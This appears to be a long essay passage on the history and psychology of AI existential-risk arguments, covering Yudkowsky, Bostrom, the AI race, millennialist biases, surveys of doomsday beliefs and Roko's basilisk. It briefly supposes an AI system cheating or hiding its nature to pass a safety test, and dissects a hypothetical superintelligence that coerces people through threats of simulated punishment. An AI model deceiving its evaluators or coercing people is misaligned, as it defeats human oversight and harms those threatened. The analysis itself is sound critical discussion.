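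The optimistic view was closer to a religious view, or at least a Platonic one, than the warning about AI, which involves no god, soul or day of judgement. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates held that anyone who truly knows what is good will do it. Yudkowsky began warning about AI when he gave up a very similar belief.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten used human evolution to explain why an AI might understand perfectly what its makers want and still not want it. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, and most educated people know this, but very few men donate as much sperm as they can. The commenter noted that Yudkowsky uses the same example.

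Critics can dispute this picture of the machine. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader named Roko, later known for the thought experiment Roko's basilisk, objected that many minds, including his own, do not maximise anything, and that nobody has to build one that does. Kantian philosophers would add that reason itself binds a thinking being to morality. If they are right, a good enough P would constrain U after all.

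Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that a superintelligence could be brilliant and deadly, not that it probably would be. The philosopher Émile Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. Toby Ord, another philosopher, estimates about a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years from "unaligned" AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones). Like Yudkowsky, Ord accepts that intelligence does not guarantee good values, so their estimates must differ because of other judgments, such as how hard it is to give a machine a safe goal and how likely people are to stop in time.

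Yudkowsky's high estimate of the risk led him to demand a halt to AI development. "Shut it all down", he wrote in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes the same demand. In 2000 he had opposed bans because he thought they would leave the technology only to outlaws, and he now has to answer that objection from others.

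In a hostile review of the book, New Statesman (2025) noted how dramatically he had changed his mind and denied that he is a serious person. But changing one's mind when an argument fails is hardly a fault in someone who assesses risks. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes a more troubling criticism. The essay credits him with many of the first arguments about AI risk but finds a dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The target date of 2010 fits that pattern, and he seems to have remained just as confident after reversing his view of what superintelligence would do to people.

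### Bostrom's double role

Nick Bostrom reached much the same warning without a public conversion. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, an international organisation for a scattered movement. In 2003 he published the example of a superintelligence that fills the world with paperclip factories because its goal is to make paperclips. His *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard book on the danger. Its central premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists Yudkowsky's work on a runaway intelligence explosion among the book's influences.

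Bostrom could warn about superintelligence while keeping his hopes for it. If a superintelligence could end disease and ageing, then humanity would lose that future as well as the present by building a bad one. The hope could also be a reason to hurry. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* notes that both Bostrom and Kurzweil presented friendly AI as a possible defence against "grey goo", or swarms of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. Readers who find all of this far-fetched can still test the orthogonality thesis, because it does not depend on anyone's desire to live forever.

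### Why hopeful people asked early

Most AI researchers in 2000 were working on narrow problems such as recognising speech, so they had no practical reason to ask what a superintelligence would want. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible or centuries away can set the question aside, but Yudkowsky hoped to see one by 2010. He expected it to be powerful enough to abolish death, and a machine that powerful could also do enormous harm. Above all, he intended to build it, so he had to decide what to put in the place of U, and he eventually found that he did not know.

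The predicted date was wrong, but it helped make the question seem urgent. An engineer with a more accurate forecast might reasonably have worked on something else.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, reached the question without hopes of technological salvation. He warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The transhumanists contributed sustained work on the problem. They set up an institute, and some of them made it their life's work to study the problem when doing so brought little academic credit.

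The same hope also slowed them down. By his own reckoning, Yudkowsky missed the flaw in his design for six years because he wanted the singularity to be safe. Later enthusiasts could start from what he had learned. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, for example, favors a positive singularity but warns that the transformation is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people are not paying attention.

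### Whether the warnings started a race

Anyone who warns that a superintelligence could destroy the world must first explain that it is possible and would be immensely powerful, and some readers are more impressed by that explanation than by the warning. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind to raise money when hardly anyone discussed the subject, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI (message reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

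Altman is not a neutral witness, since Yudkowsky had been blaming people like him for the coming end of humanity, and the newsletter took the message as a counterattack. But other evidence supports part of the message. Peter Thiel, whom New Statesman names as an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, also invested early in DeepMind. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had debated Yudkowsky online two years earlier. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg argued that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on safety first would probably not win the race. Yudkowsky replied that AI builders were going ahead without understanding even the basic dangers, while telling him that someone else would win if he delayed. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, saw no point in getting there faster with a plan that nobody knew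 to be good.

People who think the early warnings made things worse can point to the race between AI companies that followed. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a year later Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly so that Google would not control the technology alone. Researchers who thought OpenAI too careless about safety then left to found Anthropic, as Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* recounts. A warning that someone will soon build a superintelligence gives readers who trust themselves more than their rivals a reason to build it first. Altman still uses the word "singularity", which Yudkowsky tells readers of his own website to forget. According to Fortune (2025), Altman called a blog post "The Gentle Singularity" and imagined doing a decade's research in a year or even a month.

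Defenders of the early warners reply that companies would have built powerful AI anyway. They credit most of the progress to faster chips, larger datasets and researchers with no interest in the singularity, and say the prospect of profit was enough to attract investors. On this view, Yudkowsky and Bostrom affected who leads the field more than how fast it moves. Some people in their circle would rather have laboratories run by founders who have thought about extinction than by managers who have not. The warnings also drew people into safety research, some of whom now work at the companies.

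The two effects are hard to separate. If the early enthusiasm brought superintelligence forward by five years, the harm depends on whether anyone would have used those years to make it safer. The loss could be serious if scientists and governments would have noticed the danger by themselves as the machines improved. Legg's debate and Thiel's investments make it likely that the circle influenced the people who built the laboratories. The evidence that it brought superintelligence much closer is weaker, and rests heavily on a provocative message from a man with a company to promote. It is easier to count safety researchers than to show how much danger they have removed, since nobody has yet demonstrated a reliable way to give a superintelligence a safe goal. The early warnings clearly led people to consider the danger sooner, but it is still unknown whether they made humanity safer.

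## How beliefs about the end of the world change judgments of risk

Some transhumanists noticed religious overtones in their own hopes and fears. James Hughes, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, asked how those overtones affected people's judgment of danger. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, his chapter in Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, starts from research on smaller dangers. Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1987 that cultural leanings such as egalitarianism and individualism affect how people see the risks of a technology. Later studies supported him, but most were about subjects like handguns, nuclear power and radiation from mobile phones.

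Hughes thought a deeper bias takes over when the whole species is at stake. He defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and that a redeemer will punish the wicked and raise up the good. He found this pattern in Europe, India and China over several thousand years. Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha had much in common with medieval French peasants who left their fields for a would-be John the Baptist. Revolutionary socialists and fascists made similar promises without a god, appealing to science, the people or the state instead of prophecy.

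Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist behind the New God Argument, called the chapter excellent and reproduced its abstract (Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*). According to the abstract, people may overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk, and they may also respond to it badly, for instance by giving up. Someone who estimates the probability correctly can still respond badly.

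### Four ways of expecting the end

Hughes links modern talk of technological utopia and apocalypse to older types of millennialism. Three of these types get their names from Christian disputes about the thousand-year reign of Christ foretold in the Book of Revelation. Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before the thousand years begin and that the world will get worse until he does. Postmillennialists believe that he will return afterwards, once Christians have brought about a golden age. Amillennialists take the thousand years as a symbol of the present age of the Church and do not expect a golden age on earth. Messianism, which Hughes considers closely tied to millennialism, is the hope for a particular rescuer and is compatible with more than one timetable.

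Each type has a plausible counterpart in arguments about AI, and each counterpart invites its own error.

A premillennial frame of mind turns bad news into confirmation. Suppose a warner hears that a new AI system has failed a safety test and concludes that disaster is more likely than she thought. The next system passes, and she concludes that it must be hiding something, so disaster is again more likely. Bayes' theorem, which Kaplan and Garrick use to weigh evidence, does not allow both conclusions. If H is disaster and E is a failed test, then

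P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose a person who believes AI will bring about the end of the world estimates the risk from a system before a safety test. Her estimate should be an average of the two she might hold afterward, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If she would raise it to 40 percent after a failure and to 30 percent after a pass, it should already have been between 30 and 40, and a pass should lower it. She may reasonably say that a pass reassures her very little, because a clever system could cheat. But if she becomes more worried whatever the result, she has stopped using the results as evidence. This mindset also encourages fatalism, since a person who thinks the outcome is fixed has no reason to look for safeguards.

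Postmillennial thinkers tend to make the opposite error of underestimating the danger. Ray Kurzweil's forecast of rising computing power, leading to the merger of humans and machines, resembles a golden age that people build step by step. Technology has a long record of improving lives, and pessimists ought to count this as evidence. But nearly all of that record comes from tools that had no goals of their own, so it is much weaker evidence about machines that might have them.

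An amillennial attitude to AI would treat both paradise and extinction as figures of speech. Someone who holds it might deal sensibly with fraud and biased hiring software but never consider a sudden break with the past. Because most prophecies fail, this attitude is usually right, which makes it hard to abandon in the one case where it would be wrong. So sceptics can also have the biases that Hughes describes. A critic who calls a warning apocalyptic is open to the charge that he has simply assumed the future will be like the present.

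Messianic thinking leads people to wait for rescue. A government that expects a superintelligence to solve climate change within ten years might put off building power lines. Even if the chance of that were 70 percent, there would be a 30 percent chance of having neither the superintelligence's solution nor the power lines. Way of the Future did give its followers a task, but it was to please the superintelligence, and that work would not help them if the superintelligence never came.

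Hughes thought that people who know the biases typical of millennialism can separate a grounded assessment of catastrophic risk from its "psycho-cultural baggage". He did not dismiss the whole discussion as hysteria, and few transhumanists could have done so without rejecting their own beliefs. Their hope had also been useful, because it led some of them to ask early what a superintelligence would want.

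Awareness of the bias is a rather weak remedy, however. Someone who warns about AI and puts the risk at 40 percent, then learns that she has a premillennial temperament, still doesn't know whether to lower her estimate to 30 or 5, or whether she had already corrected for it. People are also better at seeing a bias in their opponents than in themselves. A more practical check is to ask whether evidence of the same quality would persuade her of a more mundane danger, such as a dam about to fail. If it would, she probably isn't persuaded by the AI case just because it is apocalyptic.

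### Measuring beliefs about the end

Hughes argued from history that such beliefs bias people's judgment, but his claim needed a test on living people. In the closest test so far, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026), four psychologists (Billet, White and colleagues) report six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a main survey of 1,409. They preregistered the main survey, making their hypothesis and analysis plan public before collecting data. This stops researchers from presenting a pattern they found by accident as one they had predicted.

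Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. That question leaves out a good deal, because some doomsday movements have started revolutions and others have sat and waited, as Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, points out in her account of the research. Billet's team used the pilot studies, on students and members of the public in Canada and the United States, to develop a questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale. It has five dimensions:

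- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human cause, or whether people's actions will bring it about
- divine cause, or whether a god or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence respondents think they have over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

Human and divine cause are separate scores, so a person can believe in both, or in neither if she expects an asteroid.

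The main survey sampled American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or had no religion. After participants completed the scale, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to read about one of five categories of global risk taken from the World Economic Forum: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological category included unregulated AI. Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how far they could tolerate its effects, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

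Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three extreme actions from the paper: spending 10 percent of American GDP on the problem (roughly three trillion dollars a year), imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and the social order.

Felton also reports that 28.9 percent of the participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. If they meant this as a forecast, a participant with forty years left to live who thought the end more likely than not within that time was assuming a risk of at least 1.7 percent a year. Toby Ord, whom critics call apocalyptic, estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, or about 0.1 percent a year, though his figure covers only that one cause. Few participants are likely to have done this calculation, and some were expecting the return of Christ rather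 than a catastrophe.

### What went with seeing more danger

Participants who thought the end was near rated the risk they had read about as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against it. Those who thought humans would cause the end also perceived more risk. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action. Petrova quotes Billet's example that a person who blames climate change on human activity will respond very differently to an environmental policy than a person who trusts in prophecy.

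People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one would expect. They also gave more support to extreme action to prevent the threat, which puzzled the researchers. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained this. One possible explanation is that the actions included martial law, which would suspend the existing order, and revolution, which would end it. Either might appeal to someone who already looks forward to what comes next. If so, the link between welcoming the end and supporting action should be weaker when researchers look at the spending question alone.

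Billet suggested to the German broadcaster DW that some people can tolerate threats that distress others because they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow it. In his view, such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world. But they may also make removing a threat seem less urgent.

Beliefs about the end of the world are moderately related to judgments of risk. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the differences between people in how severe they thought the risks were, and about 16 percent of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. The 15 percent figure corresponds to a correlation of √0.15, or about 0.39. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing that whichever of two random participants has beliefs that point to greater worry will also rate the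 risk as more severe would be right about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That is a respectable result for a questionnaire, but most of the disagreement about risk remains unexplained.

Politics does not seem to explain the link between these beliefs and people's responses. Political orientation explained less than 6 percent of the differences in the beliefs, and the beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for conservatism and neuroticism. Religious background mattered more. Evangelicals and Muslims believed most strongly that the end would have a divine cause, and they viewed it more positively. People without a religion thought the end was further off and did not look forward to it. But most participants in every group agreed that humans would play a part in the fate of the species.

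### Which comes first, the belief or the risk

The researchers assigned the risks at random, but they could not do the same with beliefs, such as whether a participant expected the Last Judgement. The survey therefore cannot establish that beliefs about the end of the world change people's judgments of risk, although that is the natural way to read it.

Judgments of risk could easily shape beliefs about the end of the world, rather than the reverse. Someone who has studied AI and concluded that it will probably kill everyone will say that the end is near, that humans will cause it, and that technological risk is severe. Her answers fit the pattern, but her belief about the end came from her risk assessment and did not distort it.

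The random assignment helps a little with this problem. If a participant expected the end only because she feared AI, that fear should not make her more worried about a collapse of supply chains, which she might have been assigned instead. If the link between expecting the end and seeing greater risk were equally strong in all five categories, that would suggest a general outlook rather than five separate conclusions. But someone who has read widely about disasters may have good reasons to worry about several of them.

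The survey did not test whether people's estimates of risk were accurate. To show that a belief makes people overestimate a danger, researchers need a correct figure to compare the estimates with, and they have such figures for car accidents but not for superintelligence. Billet and his colleagues state that apocalyptic stories have consequences whether or not they are accurate. Hughes claimed that millennial thinking makes estimates less accurate, but a correlation between beliefs and worry does not show this, because the worried people could be right.

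The study also has little data on AI. Dividing 1,409 people among five categories leaves about 280 who read about technological risk, and StudyFinds lists disinformation alongside AI in that category. Several of the other risks, such as broken supply chains, are not strictly existential. All participants in the main survey lived in the United States and either came from an Abrahamic religion or had no religion. People who think of time as a cycle might answer quite differently. Most importantly for superintelligence, nobody asked the participants whether they worshipped an AI or hoped that one would save them.

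### Giving up

Hughes warned of fatalism, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Apocalypse now*, a press release from UC Irvine, where Billet now works, the new survey challenges the older view that people who expect the end care less about the future. Participants who thought the end was close wanted more action. Yet Billet says in the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

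People might support an action in a questionnaire but not take part in it, because taking part requires more time and effort. A researcher writing on a University of Michigan blog found that people with an "apocalyptic mindset", meaning extremely negative beliefs about society's future, were less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in other ordinary political activity. The mindset predicted lower participation about as strongly as higher income predicted higher participation. This should worry those who warn about AI and want voters to demand controls on it, because a frightening message might persuade people that something drastic ought to happen while making them less likely to turn up and ask for it.

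People's judgments of risk may also depend on what they expect to happen to them after the end of the world. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016) reports five studies. In the first two, participants who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than the other participants did. In the other three, believers in a soul became more resistant to scientific evidence of such an end when they thought about symbolic immortality, which means living on through something that lasts, such as one's children or work. If humanity ended, nobody would be left to remember either. Among transhumanists, a member of the Turing Church who trusts distant aliens to resurrect everyone would be in a similar position to the believer in a soul. Someone who hopes to live on as software in a computer on Earth would not, because extinction might also leave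 nobody to keep the computer running.

Research on climate change suggests that beliefs about the end of the world may not affect judgments of risk in any simple way. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate attitudes, describes the evidence on end-times beliefs as mixed. It cites research on young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possibility of renewal rather than mere destruction. Believers who share a scripture and expect the end on the same date may still disagree about whether it would be bad.

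### A worshipper, an accelerationist and a warner

No one has given the End of World Beliefs Scale to people with strong views on superintelligence. The entries below are guesses, based on such people's writings, about how three typical kinds might answer: someone who worships a future AI, an accelerationist (an enthusiast who wants engineers to build superintelligence as fast as possible) and someone who warns about its dangers.

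| Dimension | Worshipper | Accelerationist | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Fairly near | Near | Near |
| Human cause | High, since engineers build the god | High | High |
| Divine cause | Hard to say | Low | Low |
| Personal control | Some, by winning the machine's favour | High, by speeding up the work | Varies from campaigning to despair |
| Emotional valence | Good, at least for the machine's friends | Very good | Very bad |

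The warner fits the survey results most easily. People who believed the end was near, or that humans would cause it, tended to see more danger, and those who believed it was near also tended to support extreme action. Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to shut down AI development fits this pattern well, but it would fit equally well if he had first concluded by argument that AI was dangerous and then come to expect the end as a result.

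Billet's team separated human from divine causes because most people don't believe in a god made by humans, but Levandowski's followers don't fit that distinction. The survey suggests that followers who think of superintelligence mainly as something people build would be more concerned about its dangers, while those who think of it mainly as a god would be less supportive of stopping it. The manifesto of Way of the Future, with its opposition to locking up progress, is closer to the second position.

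If only nearness and human cause mattered, accelerationists would see a great deal of danger, but many think the danger is exaggerated. This is probably because they would not call the arrival of superintelligence the end of the world. An accelerationist asked when the world will end may think of the death of the sun. Billet's remark about people with a personal role and a utopia to look forward to describes accelerationists much better. They might fully admit that superintelligence could go wrong and still find the risk easy to accept, as Yudkowsky did in 2000.

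The difference affects which arguments are useful. Explaining how AI could cause a disaster does little to persuade someone who already accepts that it could and is willing to take the chance. That person needs an argument about how severe the disaster would be, or about what would be lost by waiting a few years. A follower of a machine god may first need to hear that people can still decide whether to build it.

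People most easily substitute closeness for the other dimensions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists resets the Doomsday Clock each year and now takes rogue AI into account as well as nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us* puts the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. That figure conveys urgency very well, but no one can convert it into a probability or a date, and it does not separate the danger of AI from that of a nuclear war or a pandemic. Readers learn from the clock that experts are worried, and they still need the experts' estimates.

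### Expecting superior machines in Switzerland

For *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025) asked internet users in Switzerland directly about a machine that surpasses people. They surveyed 1,078 users aged 14 and over between June and August 2025. The sample is representative of the Swiss online population, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

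Respondents judged the statement that the future will bring "general-purpose applications with artificial intelligence" that are "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life". Forty-five percent agreed, 28 percent disagreed and 27 percent did not know. The researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence, but their wording describes something more capable than OpenAI's definition of that term requires and less capable than superintelligence.

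Of those who agreed, 59 percent expected machines of this kind within five years and another 25 percent in six to ten years. This means about 27 percent of the whole sample expected them within five years.

The researchers also asked everyone to suppose that such applications existed and to judge their effect on humanity. Sixty percent expected a negative effect, 24 percent a neutral one and 17 percent a positive one. The 60 percent figure does not measure fear of existential risk, because the question did not mention extinction. A respondent thinking of lost jobs would have given the same answer as one thinking of killer robots.

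Latzer and colleagues treat belief in such machines as a sign of transhumanism, the most widespread one in Switzerland. Their own figures make this doubtful, because 45 percent of people believe the machines are coming but only 17 percent expect a positive effect. Even if everyone who expects a positive effect is also a believer, at least 28 of the 45 percentage points, or more than 60 percent of believers, are people who do not expect the machines to do humanity good. A transhumanist could agree that the machines are coming, but so could someone who warns about AI, or anyone who has followed the news about it. Whether this forecast reflects faith depends on why people make it.

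Far fewer people agreed with statements that came closer to expressing a hope of salvation. These statements were about "convergent technologies", which combine computing with biology, nanotechnology and cognitive science. 8 percent believed that such technologies could solve almost all of society's problems, down from 13 percent in 2023. One in seven thought people had a moral duty to use them to improve themselves and human welfare.

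### Latzer's techno-religion

These questions are part of a broader theory developed by Michael Latzer, who led the Swiss survey. In *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, he argues that a new kind of religion has grown up around digital technology and transhumanist ideas. It has prophets and believers but no official church, clergy or gods. Like older religions, it gives people meaning, makes a complicated world feel manageable and promises salvation, but it promises that salvation through technology and in this life. He names Kurzweil, Musk and Bostrom among its prophets. Politicians spread the message when their digital strategies and election programmes promise, without scientific support, that AI will solve virtually all problems.

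Latzer also counts ordinary users among the believers, arguing that their habits look religious from outside even if the users do not see them that way. In the survey, 25 percent said that they begin and end their days with their favourite digital services. Another question found that 23 percent felt that a "higher, inexplicable instance" sometimes seemed to control the suggestions these services gave them, down from 30 percent two years earlier. These are loose measures of religious behaviour. A daily routine need not be religious, and respondents to the second question could have been thinking of the company that controls the suggestions and does not explain how it chooses them.

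The theory is more useful for assessing risk when it is applied to politicians. If a minister believes that AI will solve the country's problems, she has a reason to approve it quickly and to treat doubts as obstacles. This is the postmillennial error, made by someone with public money to spend. Latzer calls the general belief that every problem has a technical fix solutionism. He does not claim that all use of AI is religious, and he grants that techno-religion can satisfy real human needs. His list of prophets is less convincing because it includes Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence*, even read as prophecy, would hardly give anyone blind faith in progress.

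One Swiss result suggests that people's relationship with technology is linked to how dangerous they think it is. Among people who used generative AI at least once a month, 49 percent thought that machines superior to humans would have a negative effect on humanity, compared with 71 percent of those who used it less often or not at all. Regular users were also more inclined to transhumanist ideas and more likely to expect such machines to arrive. Age and education are unlikely to explain the gap, because they made little difference to people's views of the effect. Sex might explain some of it, since men were more hopeful than women.

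Perhaps using a chatbot every week makes AI seem less frightening, or shows people its limits. Regular users who expected superior machines did expect them slightly later than other believers. Or perhaps people who already liked the technology were the first to try it. Latzer's team could learn more by surveying the same people again after some of the others have started using chatbots.

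## Roko's basilisk and reasoning from infinite stakes

Fear of superior machines can also be personal. In July 2010, Roko, the user who had objected to Yudkowsky's picture of a maximising machine, argued that a future superintelligence might punish people for not helping to build it. Roko posted this on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded for people who want to reason better. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put a person in danger.

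### The post and the ban

Roko had a benevolent AI in mind. Yudkowsky had proposed a superintelligence that would pursue whatever humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Roko argued that even this AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risk and gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing it, because the prospect of punishment would make people give more. He called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

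Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later post on the forum, recounts that another user expected threats of torture to bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, and that Roko sided with the mob. Many retellings reverse the argument and have Roko urging people to serve the machine or give money to its builders. According to the same post, nobody who reports this has named anyone who used the argument that way. Some accounts also get the date wrong, such as Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, which puts Roko's post in 2014, the year the magazine *Slate* wrote about it.

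Yudkowsky replied within hours. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject. Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want to give them to anyone else. He also wrote that only thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail could give them a motive to carry out their threats. *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016) quotes another message from that month, in which Yudkowsky said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

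The ban lasted for years and made the idea famous. According to LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, the website RationalWiki became the main source of information about the argument, though its editors had trouble interpreting it. LessWrong's members had generally rejected the argument, but they could not say so on the forum, and outsiders took the ban as proof that members believed it. *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* credits it with starting a celebrity romance. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds the basilisk against the book because the idea came from Yudkowsky's website.

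RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake". He explained that he had never thought Roko was right but had feared that some variant of the argument might work. He considered its probability irrelevant because nobody could gain anything from hearing it. This is close to the reasoning that people criticize in the basilisk itself, and it went wrong because he assumed that banning the idea would do no harm. The ban brought his forum years of ridicule and probably introduced the idea to far more people than the post would have.

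### From a future machine to a present threat

The popular version of the argument needs four premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence that wants to do good, and it will want to have existed sooner, because it could then have saved more lives.
2. It can punish even people who died before it existed by running exact simulations of them, and whatever happens to your copy happens to you.
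3. People who think about the machine today can predict what it will do, so its future policy affects their present choices.
4. The machine will therefore carry out the punishment, because an empty threat would not have moved people who could predict it.

The last two premises come from decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But someone playing against an exact copy of herself knows that the copy will choose as she does. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so she should cooperate. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it counts only what an act causes. Yudkowsky had devised a theory that recommends cooperating,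 because it also accounts for the link between the two choices.

Such a link can also hold across time. In an example on LessWrong, Alice can read the complete program of Bob, who does not exist yet. Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice pays because she can predict Bob perfectly, not because anything travels backwards in time. In Roko's argument, people today are in Alice's position and the superintelligence is in Bob's.

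The first premise could fail in several ways. People may never build a superintelligence, or the one they build may not care when it was built. Yudkowsky denied that a machine that tortures people could count as friendly, since torture goes against common human values. The threat could also frighten people into stopping the project, which would delay the machine.

Canopy Forum reports that people on LessWrong regard a computerised duplicate of you as effectively you. Someone who thinks that a person is a particular living body can answer that the machine would be tormenting a stranger with her memories. That would be horrible for the stranger, but it would give the original person no selfish reason to obey. The machine might also lack the data for an exact copy, because emails and photographs do not record the contents of a brain. Neither objection helps people who are still alive when the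 machine arrives, since it could punish them directly.

The third premise is the weakest. Alice has Bob's whole program, but nobody today has any of the superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth" knows enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be. A person who only imagines a vengeful machine will do so whether or not the real one takes revenge.

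That leaves the machine with no reason to carry out the punishment. Once it exists, it can't change the date of its creation, and torturing people for the delay would use up computing power for no benefit. If fear made people build it sooner, it has already benefited. It would do best to let people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out. Following through could make sense only if people in the past had been able to tell a real threat from a bluff, and they lack the knowledge to do that.

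Even Alice could refuse to pay blackmailers. If Bob's program threatens only people who might give in, her refusal removes its reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky gave a numerical version of this policy in a discussion of bargaining. Suppose a fair share is $5, and someone demands $6 and threatens to leave both sides with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky would agree slightly less than five times in six. The demand would then bring in slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so that person would do better to ask for $5. Nobody has turned this into a complete theory of which threats a rational agent should ignore, but the basilisk argument fails even without one.

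### The basilisk as implicit religion

Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. She focuses on a community that wants to perfect human rationality and looks down on religion, but produced a story in which a powerful being judges the dead and torments those who failed it. Some members saw the resemblance and said they had heard about the basilisk in Sunday school. Singler does not discuss whether the argument is valid. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* is more skeptical of the religious comparison, and attributes some of the confusion to a "temptation to round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope".

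Singler's reading fits the popular version very well. In that version, the punishment is eternal, it falls on people who have heard the message and ignored it, and they can escape it through service. The reading fits Roko's post less well, because Roko advised against building the god at all. Outsiders did much of the retelling and may have added some of the religious elements. Gwern, a LessWrong user, thought that only a few people on the forum took the basilisk very seriously, though it also interested the Zizians, a fringe group linked to several killings. Singler shows how easily a story about AI can come to resemble a story about damnation, but this does not mean that LessWrong's members worried about superintelligence because they feared hell.

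### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The other half of Singler's title refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. His wager for believing in God used probability and decision theory "almost for the first time in history", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. A seminar handout, *Pascal's Wager* (2011), sets out the stakes in a table, in which u₁, u₂ and u₃ are ordinary finite values:

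| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | u₂ |
| Wager against God | u₁ | u₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × u₂

The expected value of wagering for God is infinite if p, the probability that God exists, is above zero, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite. Evidence that God is unlikely therefore makes no difference to the choice unless it lowers p to zero.

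A common reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* gives the example of a god who punishes people only if they follow Christianity. The same reply works against the basilisk, since a future machine might instead punish the people who rushed to build it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that the problem can arise without infinite stakes. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a finite but unimaginably large number of people. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger has forgotten his gun and offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the man can and will do magic for him at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for the wallet.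 The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands it over.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality, but he worried that an AI designed to multiply probabilities by values would have no such instinct, and he admitted he had no satisfactory solution. A policy of refusing all blackmail works against both his mugger and the basilisk. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that it does not help against Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a reward rather than making a threat.

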